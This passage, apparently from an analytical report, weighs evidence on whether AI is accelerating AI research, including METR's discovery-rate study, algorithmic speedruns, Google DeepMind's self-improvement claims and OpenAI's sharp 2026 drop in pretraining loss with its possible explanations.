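If AI makes researchers much faster, discoveries might also come faster outside the companies. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), by Cunningham and Rush, compared public records from before and after January 2026. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 flaws by early August, up from 6 in all of 2025. Mathematics had sped up somewhat, though Cunningham and Rush found this hard to measure.

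They found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including two that closely resemble AI research. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. AI had made five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. In a similar contest with CIFAR-10, a set of small images, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent, an improvement of a size that is not unusual for that contest.

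This is some evidence against a very large speedup in algorithmic research generally, but we can infer little from it about a frontier company. Companies may keep their best methods secret, and Anthropic limits how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building frontier language models. Spending also affects the records. The number of security flaws found may have risen fastest because people paid for so much AI time to look for them, whether or not each researcher became more productive.

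One discovery that Google DeepMind did disclose shows that a large speedup in one step can have a small effect overall. In 2025, its AlphaEvolve system made an important step in training Gemini, the company's main AI model, 23 percent faster, but total training time fell by only 1 percent. Under Amdahl's law, that step must have taken about 5 percent of the original training time.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

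The following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links self-improvement to a faster launch schedule. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, since each release may be a smaller improvement.

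Both accounts may be right. AI could contribute a lot while progress stays steady, if discoveries are getting harder about as fast as AI's contribution grows. A modest uplift would also be hard to see in an index of capabilities. In Greenblatt's conversion, an uplift of 1.5 speeds up progress by only 17 percent, which a few unusually good or bad models could hide. The October report is therefore evidence against a large uplift at Google DeepMind, but not a small one.

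### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

The sharpest acceleration appears in OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, even though it gave competitors information, because he wanted companies to agree on shared safety measures.

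Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI's researchers became seven times as productive. Under Greenblatt's conversion, a sevenfold speedup in AI progress would imply a researcher uplift of about 70, far above the 12 implied by METR's highest result for Anthropic. An uplift of 70 is also well outside the range where he trusts the formula, and nobody knows how much research a given drop in loss requires.

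The ratio is so high partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through training after pretraining. In an example from Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and also pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's research was therefore not slow during the period when its loss barely changed, and comparing later progress with that period exaggerates the change.

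The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how the models divide text into pieces. He doubts that the acceleration is an artifact, but considers it possible.

Even if the drop is real, AI need not have caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply all those methods together and use computing power it previously couldn't. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation. If this explanation is right, much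 of the drop in 2026 came from work people did in 2024 and 2025, when AI could help them far less.
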